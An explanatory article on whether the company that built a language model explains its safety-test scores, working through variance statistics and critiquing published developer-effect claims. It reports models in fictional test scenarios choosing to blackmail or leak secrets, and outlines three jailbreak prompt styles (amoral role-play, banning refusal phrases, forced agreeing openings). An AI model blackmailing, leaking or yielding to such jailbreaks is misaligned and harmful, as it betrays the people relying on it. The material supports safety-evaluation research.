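# How much of an AI model's measured safety is explained by which company built it

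## What it means for a developer to explain safety

Researchers test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for unsafe behaviour before and after release. They give a model a fixed set of requests or tasks, some of them harmful, and count how often it does something it ought to refuse. Scores vary widely between models, but models from the same company often have similar scores. Anyone choosing a supplier or drafting a rule may therefore want to know how much of the variation is associated with the company that built the model, and how much with the model's size, general ability or age, or with the test itself.

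*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tests models' safety in the languages and settings of particular countries. In Korean, SK Telecom's A.X-K1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did almost equally well on general-knowledge questions, with 82.4 and 84.6 per cent correct. But their attack success rates, the share of attempts to obtain harmful help that worked, were 90.0 and 45.3 per cent. We can't tell from these two models how much of that gap someone could have predicted from the companies' names alone, because the models also differ in other ways. We would need several models from each of several companies to start to separate the developer's effect from those other differences.

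### Measured safety, developers and rival explanations

Measured safety is a model's score on a stated test of harmful, deceptive or rule-breaking behaviour, and it has no meaning apart from that test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task a model completes, but last at recognising harmless records of agent behaviour as harmless. It may have ranked first partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a weak model can score well through incompetence. *XL-SafetyBench* reports a similar case. Two small models, CroissantLLM and Kumru-2B, had low attack success rates, but they also scored close to chance on four-option knowledge questions. A low rate of harm can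 mean that a model refuses harmful tasks or that it is unable to do them.

The developer is the company or laboratory that trained the model. A different company may host it, because anyone can download and serve an open-weight model. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) compared 18 models from six developers. It attributed each hosted model to the organisation that produced its weights and excluded any model whose origin remained unclear.

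The developer effect is the part of a safety score that models from one developer share with each other but not with other developers' models. Several other factors can make scores similar in the same way.

Model size is an obvious alternative explanation for differences between developers. If small models behave alike, a company that releases only small models will seem to have its own safety style. There is little evidence of a strong size effect, however, at least within families of related models. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no systematic relation between size and the endorsement of limits on rights in the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models scored about 75 points above Google's Gemma models on one group of scenarios, and the gap changed little with size. But those scenarios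 tested instruction-following, and according to the paper, the scores would shift with a different judge or set of scenarios.

Architecture also matters, and it can vary within one company. The same paper compared two Qwen models, a sparse one that uses only about a tenth of its parameters at a time and a smaller, dense one that uses them all. The sparse model scored about 12 points lower on safety. Alibaba built both models, so the developer explains none of that difference.

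Capability is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a more able model may be better at both spotting a harmful request and carrying one out. But models of similar ability can differ widely in measured safety. Wang and colleagues placed models in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among three models with nearly the same score on knowledge tests, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided both in 99 per cent of its decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 in 19 per cent.

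Release date can also mislead. If methods improve everywhere, a company whose older models happen to be in the sample will look worse. Bosnjakovic found that the newer generation scored better in 26 of 30 comparisons within four companies. Whether a model's weights are open or closed can also affect its score. A developer that serves a closed model can add external safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, while a downloaded model arrives without them. A test run through the company's own service may therefore measure the model and these safeguards together.

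### Dividing up the variance

Variance measures how spread out scores are. It is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Squaring stops distances above and below the mean from cancelling. The sum of these squared distances, called the sum of squares, splits exactly into a part that lies between groups and a part that lies within them.

Take an invented test on which three developers have three models each.

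| Developer | Unsafe-response rates of its models (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 10, 15 | 10 |
| B | 20, 25, 30 | 25 |
| C | 35, 40, 45 | 40 |

The nine rates average 25, and their squared distances from that average add up to 1,500. Each developer's three models have rates 5 points below, equal to and 5 points above that developer's own average, so their squared distances from it add up to 50 per developer, or 150 in all. The remaining 1,350 comes from differences between developers. Three models belong to a developer whose average is 15 points below the overall average and three to one whose average is 15 points above it, which gives 6 × 15² = 1,350.

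Eta-squared (η²) is the between-developer part as a share of the total:

η² = between-developer sum of squares ÷ total sum of squares = 1,350 ÷ 1,500 = 0.90

Someone who knew only the overall average would do best to guess 25 for every model, and the squared errors would total 1,500. Someone who also knew each model's developer and the developers' averages would guess 10, 25 or 40, and the total would fall to 150, a cut of 90 per cent. This slightly overstates the benefit of knowing the developer, because each developer's average includes the model being guessed. If the guesser instead predicts each model's score from other models only, using the average of the developer's other two models when the developer is known and of all eight others when it isn't, knowing the developer cuts the squared error by 82 per cent.

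Even meaningless labels would produce some difference between group averages, so η² runs too high, above all when groups are many and small. Epsilon-squared (ε²) takes off the amount that grouping would explain by chance. To find that amount, divide the within-developer sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, which are the nine models less the three averages: 150 ÷ 6 = 25. Multiply by the degrees of freedom between developers, which are one fewer than the number of developers, and subtract:

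ε² = (1,350 − 2 × 25) ÷ 1,500 = 0.87

The correction is small here because the groups barely overlap. *Is Omega Squared Less Biased?* (Okada, 2013) compared the three common indices of this kind in a simulation with a million replications per condition and found that ε² was the least biased.

*Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* (Peres, 2025) distinguishes two statistics called epsilon-squared. The ordinary ε² equals the "adjusted R²" of a regression. The rank-based version replaces each score with its rank from lowest to highest, and in its usual form it does not correct for chance. For the nine invented models, the rank-based version is 0.90, the same as η² and higher than the ordinary ε². A reader who sees "ε²" in a paper and assumes it is corrected for chance may therefore be wrong.

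The intraclass correlation (ICC) starts from a slightly different picture. Each model's score consists of an overall average, a shift common to its developer and a shift of its own. The ICC is the variance of the developer shifts divided by the variance of both shifts together, which also makes it the expected correlation between two models from the same developer. Atenafu, Hamid and colleagues (2012), in *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient*, give the standard estimate in terms of mean squares, which are sums of squares divided by their degrees of freedom. The between-developer mean square is 1,350 ÷ 2 = 675 and the within-developer one is 25. With three models per developer,

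ICC = (675 − 25) ÷ (675 + 2 × 25) = 0.90

η² describes only these nine models, while the ICC treats the three developers as a sample from a wider population of developers. Three is a very small sample, and the standard estimate of the ICC also tends to be too low. In the smallest samples that Atenafu and colleagues simulated, estimates of a true ICC of 0.50 averaged 0.47, or 0.44 when the group shifts followed a skewed distribution.

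### Ninety per cent of what?

All three figures describe variation in the nine models' average scores. Individual responses vary far more. Suppose each invented model answers 100 prompts and a grader marks every answer safe or unsafe. Of the 900 responses, a quarter are unsafe. Coded as zeros and ones, they have a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The variance between developers, on the same scale, is 0.015, so the developer's share is 0.015 ÷ 0.1875, or 8 per cent.

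The models are the same, but the total variance is larger because it now includes differences between answers from the same model. Many of those differences come from the prompts, since some prompts draw unsafe answers from almost every model and others from none. If every model failed on the hardest prompts first, with the safest model failing on the 5 hardest and the least safe on the 45 hardest, the prompts alone would account for about 60 per cent of the variance among responses. All differences between the models, including those due to the developer, would account for about 9 per cent.

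Real data show the same contrast. Bosnjakovic had models fill blanks in short passages from five options ordered along a scale. In one version of the test for false balance, which means treating two sides as equal when the evidence favours one, 18 models gave roughly 1,818 responses. The Kruskal–Wallis statistic, which measures how far the models differed in rank, was 27.7. Dividing it by one less than the number of responses gives the share of variation in ranked responses explained by differences between models. That share is about 1.5 per cent, when chance alone would give about 0.9. But on average scores, the study found that developers differed from each other about as much as models from one developer did. Such data could fairly be reported as "developer explains almost nothing" or as "developer matters about as much as the choice of model".

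The right denominator depends on the decision. Variation among individual responses is more useful for predicting whether a particular request will get a harmful answer, and the request itself may matter most there. Variation among models' averages is better for comparing companies, provided the test is long enough. On 100 prompts, a model with a true unsafe rate of 25 per cent will often score four points too high or too low by chance. In the invented example, models from the same developer differ by only five points, so chance errors of that size could account for much of the spread between them, and a short test would then understate the developer's share.

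The developer's share also depends on which models are compared. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked the same question about capability. They divided the variation in 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning exam, among training compute, release period, developer and the individual model. Because these factors overlap, they averaged each one's contribution over every order in which it could be added. Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32 per cent of the variation and the developer for about 14. In narrower samples, limited to ten major developers or to their larger or smaller models, the developer's share rose as high as 34 per cent. The individual model accounted for between 32 and 47 per cent. A company can have a real advantage on average and still release very uneven models.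 Even after allowing for developer, date and compute, the major developers' models at the 90th percentile turned compute into exam performance 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

So a variance share without its denominator and its list of models is close to meaningless.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that the developer explains safety may mean that developers differ, that the difference persists from one release to the next, or that company practice causes it. Writers often conflate these claims. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) put Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google in its top tier and suggested that the result may reflect their priorities, histories and scale of deployment. But its data had not firmly established the pattern it was trying to explain. With ten evaluations per model, no model differed significantly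 from the others after correction for multiple comparisons, despite a 34-point gap between the best and worst averages.

The easiest claim to support is that developers differ. It requires several models per developer, a common test, and a properly corrected estimate of the share of variance explained by developer. It applies only to the models in the sample.

Showing that differences between companies persist requires release dates, which the nine invented scores lack. The three models from each company might be three sizes launched on the same day, or they might be successive releases, with A's unsafe rate rising from 5 to 15 per cent while C's falls from 45 to 35. In the second case, the gap between A and C would have halved, from 40 points to 20, but η² would still be 0.90. To learn whether a company's reputation helps predict how safe its next model will be, researchers have to track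 the companies over time and check whether their order holds.

The causal claim, that organisational practice produces the differences in scores, needs still more evidence. Organisational practice means what a developer chooses to do about safety in training, testing, release and correction. Suppose A builds only large models, B only medium ones and C only small ones. Sorting the nine models by size would give the same groups as sorting them by maker, so size would "explain" the same 90 per cent. It would be impossible to tell from the nine scores alone which explanation was right. Separating the effects of size and developer would require small models from A and large ones from C, and a statistical model with a separate term for each factor.

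Even if model size were ruled out, differences between companies could still have several causes. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* takes the absence of a size effect as evidence for "deeper properties of training data or alignment procedures", which is plausible, but training data and alignment procedures are two different causes. Bosnjakovic lists the training corpus, architecture, post-training and system configuration among the factors that the label "organisation" combines, and makes no causal claim about alignment policy. Wang and colleagues likewise treat their differences between organisations as associations. A developer that changed its safety training, kept the rest of its process fixed and let outsiders test both versions would provide far better evidence of how its practices affect safety than a ranking of companies can.

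## The claim that the developer matters 57 times more than model size

The claim comes from *Safety Training Return on Investment* by Failure-First, a research project that tests how AI models respond to attempts to get harmful help from them. The project compared 21 models with between 1.2 billion and 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and sorted them into 12 groups by provider, the company behind each model. Provider accounted for 65.3 per cent of the variance in attack success rate, and parameter count for 1.1 per cent. The project divided the first figure by the second and concluded that provider is 57.5 times more predictive than size.

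Failure-First also published the ratio in an article for buyers of AI systems, which advised them not to select models on parameter count alone. That advice may well be sound, but arithmetic on the project's own numbers shows that the ratio is not.

### Twelve averages for 21 models

A language model graded the answers. Each tested model's attack success rate is the share of its gradable answers that fully complied with a harmful request, and every model had at least 20 gradable answers. The share of the variation in these rates explained by provider is η², and the share explained by size comes from a straight line fitted to the 21 rates. The line gives a model with one billion parameters an expected rate of 27.2 per cent, and the expected rate falls by 0.6 percentage points with each doubling of size.

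The graded transcripts and code needed to repeat the analysis are in a private repository, which researchers from recognised institutions can access only under a non-disclosure agreement, according to *Failure-First*, a draft paper on the benchmark (Wedd, 2026). The calculations below therefore use the published totals and assume that each model counted once, regardless of how many answers its rate was based on.

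If someone assigned the 21 models at random to 12 invented companies, the companies' average scores would still differ, because most averages would come from only one or two models. At least three companies would have a single model, whose score would also be the company's average, so the company label would "explain" that score perfectly. With 21 companies for 21 models, the labels would explain all the variation in scores.

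The amount that random labels explain on average depends only on the number of groups and models. Once the overall average is fixed, 21 scores have 20 degrees of freedom, and 12 company averages use up 11 of them. The expected η² is therefore

(12 − 1) ÷ (21 − 1) = 11 ÷ 20 = 0.55

So a provider label with no bearing on safety would account for 55 per cent of the variance on average. Failure-First found 65.3. An F-test checks whether luck would often produce an excess of that size, by comparing the variance per degree of freedom between companies with the variance per degree of freedom within them:

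F = (0.653 ÷ 11) ÷ (0.347 ÷ 9) = 1.54

Chance alone would give an F at least this large about 26 per cent of the time. To pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, the provider's share would have had to reach about 79 per cent. The ordinary ε², which corrects for this, is

ε² = 0.653 − 11 × (0.347 ÷ 9) = 0.23

About two-thirds of the published share disappears, and the remaining 23 per cent is not clearly different from zero. With fewer than two models per company on average, the sample is too small to show whether developers differ.

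### Why the ratio has no meaning

Comparing the provider's share of the variance with the size share is unfair because grouping by provider allows a more flexible fit. It fits 12 separate averages to the scores, which adds 11 free numbers beyond the overall average, while fitting a line to size adds only one, the slope. In a sample of 21 models, each free number explains 5 per cent of the variance on average even if it has nothing to do with safety. Eleven of them explain 55 per cent, so provider would usually appear to explain far more than size even if neither were related to safety.

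Size explained 1.1 per cent of the variation in measured safety, less than the 5 per cent that a measurement unrelated to safety would explain on average. The published p-value for size is 0.64, which means that if size had no bearing on safety, its share would still be 1.1 per cent or lower about 36 per cent of the time. Failure-First got its figure of 57 by dividing by this 1.1, and dividing by a number close to zero makes almost anything look huge. Random company labels would be expected to explain 55 per cent, about 50 times the share for size.

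Correcting for chance lowers the provider's share to 23 per cent and the size share to about minus 4 per cent, so the ratio between them is no longer meaningful. A corrected share is negative when a factor explains less than chance would. The uncorrected size share of 1.1 per cent is also very imprecise. With 21 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation between size and attack success runs from about −0.51 to 0.34. Size could account for anything from none of the variance to about a quarter of it, and at a quarter the uncorrected ratio would be about 2.5.

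The two shares may also overlap. Failure-First estimated each one separately, so if some companies had mainly large models in the sample, any effect of size on their scores was also counted towards the provider. The project then subtracted both shares from 100 and treated the remaining 33.6 per cent as variation that neither factor explained, which is valid only if provider and size are unrelated. A fairer test of Failure-First's claim would include both factors in one statistical model and check how much each helps to predict the scores of AI models that weren't used to fit it.

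### Other versions of the figure

Failure-First has published at least three estimates of the developer's lead over size, and they differ widely.

| Sample | Measure | Provider or family | Size | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 models, 12 providers | η² | 65.3% | 1.1% | 57.5 |
| 15 providers | η² | 29.5% | about 2% | 15 |
| 57 models, grouped by family | ICC | 41.6% | about 2% | 21 |

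The size figure in the second and third rows comes from 24 models with known parameter counts. Across those models, the correlation between size and attack success was −0.14. In the 15-provider analysis, Failure-First also counted partial compliance as a successful attack, and it acknowledged that the provider effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.29).

The ICC is the most useful of the three provider figures because having many small groups doesn't by itself inflate it. It suggests that related models are moderately similar. But Failure-First gives it without a confidence interval and compares it with a figure for model size from a different set of models. The grading was also rough, since the project's grader, a small model called DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, wrongly flagged 30.8 per cent of 39 harmless cases.

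Failure-First's *The Scale of the Problem*, an update that mentions 24 models, repeats the ratio of 57.5 but mixes two analyses. It pairs the correlation of −0.14 with a size share of 1.1 per cent, but the square of −0.14 is 0.020, or 2 per cent. The 1.1 per cent and the provider share of 65.3 per cent both come from the earlier analysis of 21 models. Dividing 65.3 by 2 would give a ratio of about 33. The project's annual report, *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (Wedd, 2026), keeps the general claim that provider matters more than size but leaves out the ratio.

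### Some of the "providers" are not developers

The largest provider in the 21-model analysis is "ollama", with 728 graded answers. Ollama is software for running downloaded models from many developers on one's own computer. Song and Jones (2026), writing for the same project, explain that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B can appear in the project's data under three names, one of them an Ollama tag. The "ollama" group may therefore combine models from several companies, while other models from those companies are grouped separately. The 15-provider analysis has a similar fault, because it lists "Meta" and "Meta-Llama" separately and puts them in different safety tiers. Such errors could raise or lower the developer's apparent share.

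They also do not separate the effect of the developer from the effect of the host. Failure-First's *Frontier Model Safety* reports that three models from Google, Meta and Nvidia gave no harmful help in 50 tests each when the project reached them through the free tier of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Through Ollama, the same models had attack success rates of 20 to 75 per cent. The developer cannot explain this gap, which the project attributes to external safeguards on OpenRouter.

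### Different prompts, weak models and uncertain sizes

Failure-First acknowledges several other weaknesses, including that different providers' models received partly different prompts. If one company's models got harder prompts, they would look less safe, and the analysis would attribute the difference to the company. Failure-First argues that prompt selection alone is unlikely to produce an effect as large as 65.3 per cent. But random grouping would produce 55 per cent even if every model had received the same prompts, so the size of the effect is little reassurance.

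Some small models may also have looked safe because they were incompetent. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model complied in none of its 21 graded answers, and the project suspects that it was too weak to follow complicated prompts. (Zero out of 21 is also compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 15 per cent.) Such failures can hide a real size effect. If the smallest models score well because they are incapable of harm and the largest because they are better at refusing, the models in between will score worst, and a straight line fitted to all of them may be flat.

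The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be counted in two ways, because the model uses only some of its parameters at each step. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time. Failure-First counted all 671 billion, which put R1 at the far end of the size range, where a single model has the most influence on the slope. Counting only the active parameters would reduce R1's size by a factor of about 18, or more than four doublings.

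Other sizes are estimates. Failure-First's *The Capability-Safety Transition Zone*, a related analysis of 44 models, puts OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini at about 8 billion parameters each. The attack success rate was 51.7 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.0 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. OpenAI built both models, so the provider explains none of this difference, although the project cites it as evidence that provider matters more than size.

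### What survives

There is no clear size trend among either the 21 models or the 44. Attack success rates for the 44 rise and fall across eight size bands, but the bands are a poor guide because single models dominate some of them. For example, DeepSeek R1 supplied 148 of the 156 answers in the band above 200 billion parameters.

The 21-model sample could also be too small to reveal a large effect of model size. Failure-First estimates that it would take 60 or more models to detect a change of 2 to 3 points per doubling of size. The sample spans about nine doublings, so a change at that rate would add up to 18 to 27 points. The gap between Anthropic and Nvidia, the most and least resistant of the providers with at least 50 graded answers, was 30 points.

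Size may have opposite effects at different companies. OpenAI's models had attack success rates of 51.7 per cent at an assumed 8 billion parameters, 40.7 at 120 billion and 15.3 at 200 billion. Mistral's rose from zero at 7 billion to 29.5 per cent at 123 billion, while Nvidia's stayed between 36 and 41 per cent from 9 to 30 billion. These are too few models to establish a trend at any company, and OpenAI's also come from different generations. But a single line fitted to all the companies would average out opposite trends, so the flat line is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. The effect of size may depend on training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that larger models were not consistently harder to attack without explicit safety training, but that they needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks when researchers trained them to do so.

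A larger study did find a link between model size and safety. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models the same 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. Among 46 open-weight models, larger ones tended to break medical-ethics rules less often (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.015).

Nakao and Takemoto's data also contain a more convincing group difference. Based on their Kruskal–Wallis statistic, model family accounts for 61 per cent of the variation in ranks (43.5 ÷ 71). That is close to Failure-First's 65.3 per cent, but with 72 models in only seven groups, chance would produce about 8 per cent. Families are not quite the same as developers, since Google has two, Gemini and Gemma. Among the open-weight models, the differences between families disappeared once Nakao and Takemoto allowed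 for size and release date, although they had only four families to compare.

Other evidence supports the weaker claim that related models behave alike. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that models' tendency to refuse or comply varied less within families than between them, across several generations and sizes. But a family's behaviour on one test may be a poor guide to its behaviour on another. The Llama models in that paper almost never produced unsafe text on a test of hateful language, while Llama had the highest violation rate of any family in the hospital-robot study, at 81 per cent on average.

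Failure-First attributes differences in attack success rates to how much each company invests in safety. It calls Google and Anthropic "over-invested" because their rates were 16.3 and 13.8 points lower than model size predicts, and Nvidia "under-invested" because its rate was 13.9 points higher. But the project didn't measure any company's spending, staffing or training effort. It inferred investment from the rates and then used investment to explain them. Song and Jones are more cautious about the project's public catalogue of attack success rates, warning readers not to treat a model's rate as a safety ranking or a verdict on the laboratory that built it.

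## Differences between developers after adjusting for capability

Failure-First's figures don't rule out that the safer companies simply build more capable models. To test this, Wang and colleagues measured safety and capability in the same models and checked how similar one developer's models still were after adjusting for capability.

### The models and the tests

The study's first panel had 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers. Six came from OpenAI but only one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere, too few to compare developers. According to the study's records, the researchers tried to add 25 more models in two rounds in July 2026. Kimi-K2.6 and two Nemotron-3 models failed because they gave too few usable answers or never stopped reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 failed because of routing problems. The researchers also dropped DeepSeek-R1 from the first panel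 because its long answers on one of the knowledge tests were unstable. All six models were excluded for technical failures, regardless of their safety scores, which left 41 models from 12 developers.

The capability measure averages standardised scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. The researchers used 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers ran both tests themselves under uniform conditions instead of relying on companies' published scores.

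They measured safety in two ways. Misalignment safety is how often a model avoided both blackmail and leaking in 100 decisions across the fictional scenarios. Jailbreak safety is how well a model refuses 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreaks, or prompts designed to get around refusals. One asks the model to play an amoral character, another forbids the usual phrases of refusal, and the third tells it to begin its answer by agreeing. The role-play prompt alone would have been a poor test because 11 of the 22 original models refused every request under it. MiniMax-M3 has only a jailbreak result because its answers to the fictional scenarios were cut short, so the misalignment results cover 40 models.

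GPT-4o graded both tests. The researchers compared its grades with a second model's, and the two graders ranked the tested models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.98.

### How the adjustment works

Wang and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by safety, fitted a straight line that predicts safety rank from capability rank, and measured each model's distance above or below the line, called the residual. The residual shows how much safer or less safe a model is than others of similar capability. If developers make no difference, each company's residuals should scatter around zero.

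Suppose developers A and B have three models each, all ranked on capability and on safety, with higher ranks for more capable or safer models. The line that best fits these invented ranks is expected safety rank = 2.8 + 0.2 × capability rank.

| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank | Expected safety rank | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 4 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| A2 | 3 | 5 | 3.4 | +1.6 |
| A3 | 5 | 6 | 3.8 | +2.2 |
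| B1 | 2 | 1 | 3.2 | −2.2 |
| B2 | 4 | 2 | 3.6 | −1.6 |
| B3 | 6 | 3 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

All of A's models are safer than their capability predicts, and all of B's are less safe. The developer explains 77 per cent of the variance in the original safety ranks and 91 per cent of the variance that remains after adjusting for capability. The share rises because the adjustment removes some variation that the developer didn't explain.

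The method also gives capability first claim on any overlap. If A's three models had been the three most capable as well as the three safest, in the same order, the line would have fitted perfectly and left nothing for the developer to explain. So a developer effect that remains after this adjustment is, if anything, on the low side, at least if the capability measure is a good one. (Whether to remove capability at all is a separate question, because a developer's choices also shape how capable its models are.)

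### A third to a half of what remains

The comparison included only the seven developers with at least three models each, for a total of 33 models. The developer effect, measured by ε², was 0.34 for misalignment safety and 0.57 for jailbreak safety.

This ε² is a hybrid of the two statistics that share the name. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the Kruskal–Wallis test, so it uses ranks, but they also corrected it for chance. The standard formula for the corrected version is

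ε² = (H − k + 1) ÷ (n − k)

where H is the Kruskal–Wallis statistic, k the number of developers and n the number of models. It gives the same result as the ordinary ε² applied to ranks.

The paper also reports uncorrected shares of variance of 0.508 and 0.674. With 33 models in seven groups, random labels would be expected to explain 6 ÷ 32, or 19 per cent, of the variance. Correcting for this gives 0.39 and 0.60, slightly more than the published ε². The difference may arise because the Kruskal–Wallis test ranks the residuals, while the uncorrected shares may be calculated from them directly. Either way, the effect is larger than Failure-First's corrected figure of 0.23, and it is based on almost five models per developer instead of fewer than two.

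Chance is also a less likely explanation here. Working backwards from the formula gives an H of about 14.8 for misalignment and 20.8 for jailbreaks. If developer labels were unrelated to the scores, values that high would occur about 2 per cent of the time for misalignment and 0.2 per cent for jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues chose not to report such probabilities because they consider the labels not interchangeable between models. They present the effects as a description of these 33 models, not of developers in general.

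To check whether a single company was responsible for the effect, the researchers recalculated it with each developer left out in turn. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for misalignment and from 0.41 to 0.69 for jailbreaks. The misalignment figure was lowest without Anthropic, whose models scored close to the maximum. These ranges show how much the effect depends on any one company, but they aren't confidence intervals, which would probably be wider.

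The misalignment test may have a smaller developer effect partly because it is less consistent than the jailbreak test. Models that avoided blackmail did not always avoid leaking, and the estimated reliability of the combined score was 0.70, compared with 0.97 for the jailbreak test. Random error in the decisions was about 4 percentage points for a typical model, against a spread of 26 points between models, so most of the inconsistency seems to come from real differences in how models handle the two situations.

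### Capability predicts little

The rank correlation between capability and safety was −0.16 for misalignment safety, across all 40 models, and +0.34 for jailbreak safety, across 41 models. Squared, these correlations mean that capability accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in misalignment safety ranks and about 12 per cent in jailbreak safety ranks, which is too little to explain much of the difference between developers.

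Nor did the correlation have the same sign at every company. Six developers had at least four models each:

| Developer | Models | Capability and misalignment safety | Capability and jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

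More capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to be safer on both tests, while those from Google, Meta and Mistral tended to be less safe. Alibaba's more capable models resisted jailbreaks better but were more likely to blackmail or leak.

The differences in sign between the correlations in this table could be mostly luck. Two unrelated rankings of four models match perfectly, or are exact opposites, one time in 12, and the table has 12 correlations. The table does rule out a strong link between capability and safety that holds at every company, so a single line fitted to all the companies adjusts only roughly for capability. If capability relates to safety differently at different developers, some of that difference ends up in the residuals.

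Safety scores also varied widely among the most capable models. Among models more than 0.4 above the average on the capability scale, misalignment safety ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, almost the full scale, and jailbreak safety ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. Across the full panel, Mistral-Large had the lowest jailbreak safety score, 0.09, while Anthropic and OpenAI had models at 0.98 and 0.99.

The adjustment covers only capability, but models from different developers also differed in size, release date, openness and any external safeguards that came with the service. The researchers accessed the added models through OpenRouter without fixing which host or version they used. Failure-First had attributed a large gap in attack success to safeguards on OpenRouter, so hosts could account for some of the apparent developer effect.

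### A trade-off that disappeared

An earlier result from the same project shows how unreliable small panels are. In R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records did worse on AgentHarm, the test of harmful tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02, and the apparent trade-off between good judgement and good behaviour disappeared.

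Seven models are too few to distinguish a trade-off from chance. Two unrelated rankings of seven models have a correlation of at least 0.64, positive or negative, about one time in seven. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger. Even the correlation across all 18 models was fragile, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer was left out.

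The link between capability and misalignment also weakened as the panel grew. It was −0.44 among the first 21 models with capability scores, which suggested that more capable models were more prone to blackmail and leaking, but +0.07 among the 19 models added later. The change could be due to chance, because the 95 per cent interval for the shift between the original and the full panel runs from −0.25 to +0.78.

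The seven-developer comparison uses more models than the trade-off that disappeared, but its individual groups are just as small. Adding models from the same companies would help only up to a point, because a claim about developers in general needs more developers. After adjusting for capability, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of +0.72 with jailbreak safety across 19 models from only eight developers. When the researchers repeatedly resampled whole developers, the interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97.

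### What has changed since *Safetywashing*

The practice of checking safety tests against capability owes much to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), whose title refers to passing off capability gains as safety progress. The researchers combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score, using the weighted combination on which the models differed most, and compared it with safety scores across 26 chat models.

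Scores on around half of the safety tests that Ren and colleagues examined largely tracked capability. The ETHICS test of moral knowledge had a correlation of 0.82 with the capability score, higher than the average correlation of about 0.68 between two ability tests. But on three jailbreak tests, the more capable models were somewhat less safe, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. Ren and colleagues also classed GPQA as a safety test, because researchers used it to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Its correlation with capability was 0.78, and Wang and colleagues now use it to measure capability.

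Ren and colleagues recommended reporting each safety test's correlation with capability, but Wang and colleagues later found that this correlation can depend on how the test is scored. On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated with MMLU at +0.71, while accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only +0.16. The correlation for jailbreaks also changed, from negative in 2024 to +0.34 on the larger panel in 2026. Safety training may have improved most in the most capable models, but the comparison can't establish that because the two studies used different models and attacks.

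A correlation across many companies' models also doesn't show what would happen if one model became more or less capable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gets closer by comparing models fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples with the original models. Fine-tuning can make a model less competent as well as worse behaved, and lost competence can look like bad behaviour, for instance when a model no longer recalls the right fact. The benchmark therefore flags any model whose capability score is more than five percentage points below the original's. It also compares pairs of models that had similar training on different content, and the content made a difference beyond any loss of capability. The same design would suit measuring a developer's effect on safety, but outsiders rarely have two versions of a company's model that differ only in safety training.

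### Why scale is hard to measure

MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning on set questions, so the adjustment misses skills such as planning and using tools. MMLU, which makes up half of the capability measure, also does little to separate the best models because their scores are close to the maximum. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025, and a model can't legitimately score much above 93 because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors.

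A broader measure of capability would help. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on one capability scale using results from 38 tests. Its method estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. But any single capability number will miss developers' specialised strengths. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. If such a strength also affects safety scores, its effect will appear in a residual analysis as a difference between developers.

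Adjusting for scale, meaning a model's size or the computing power used to train it, is harder still. Ren and colleagues estimated training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens (the chunks of text a model learns from), which they could do for 21 of their 26 chat models. Among base models, which have not yet had chat training, the rankings by compute and by capability were almost identical (correlation 0.965), so compute was a good stand-in for capability at that time.

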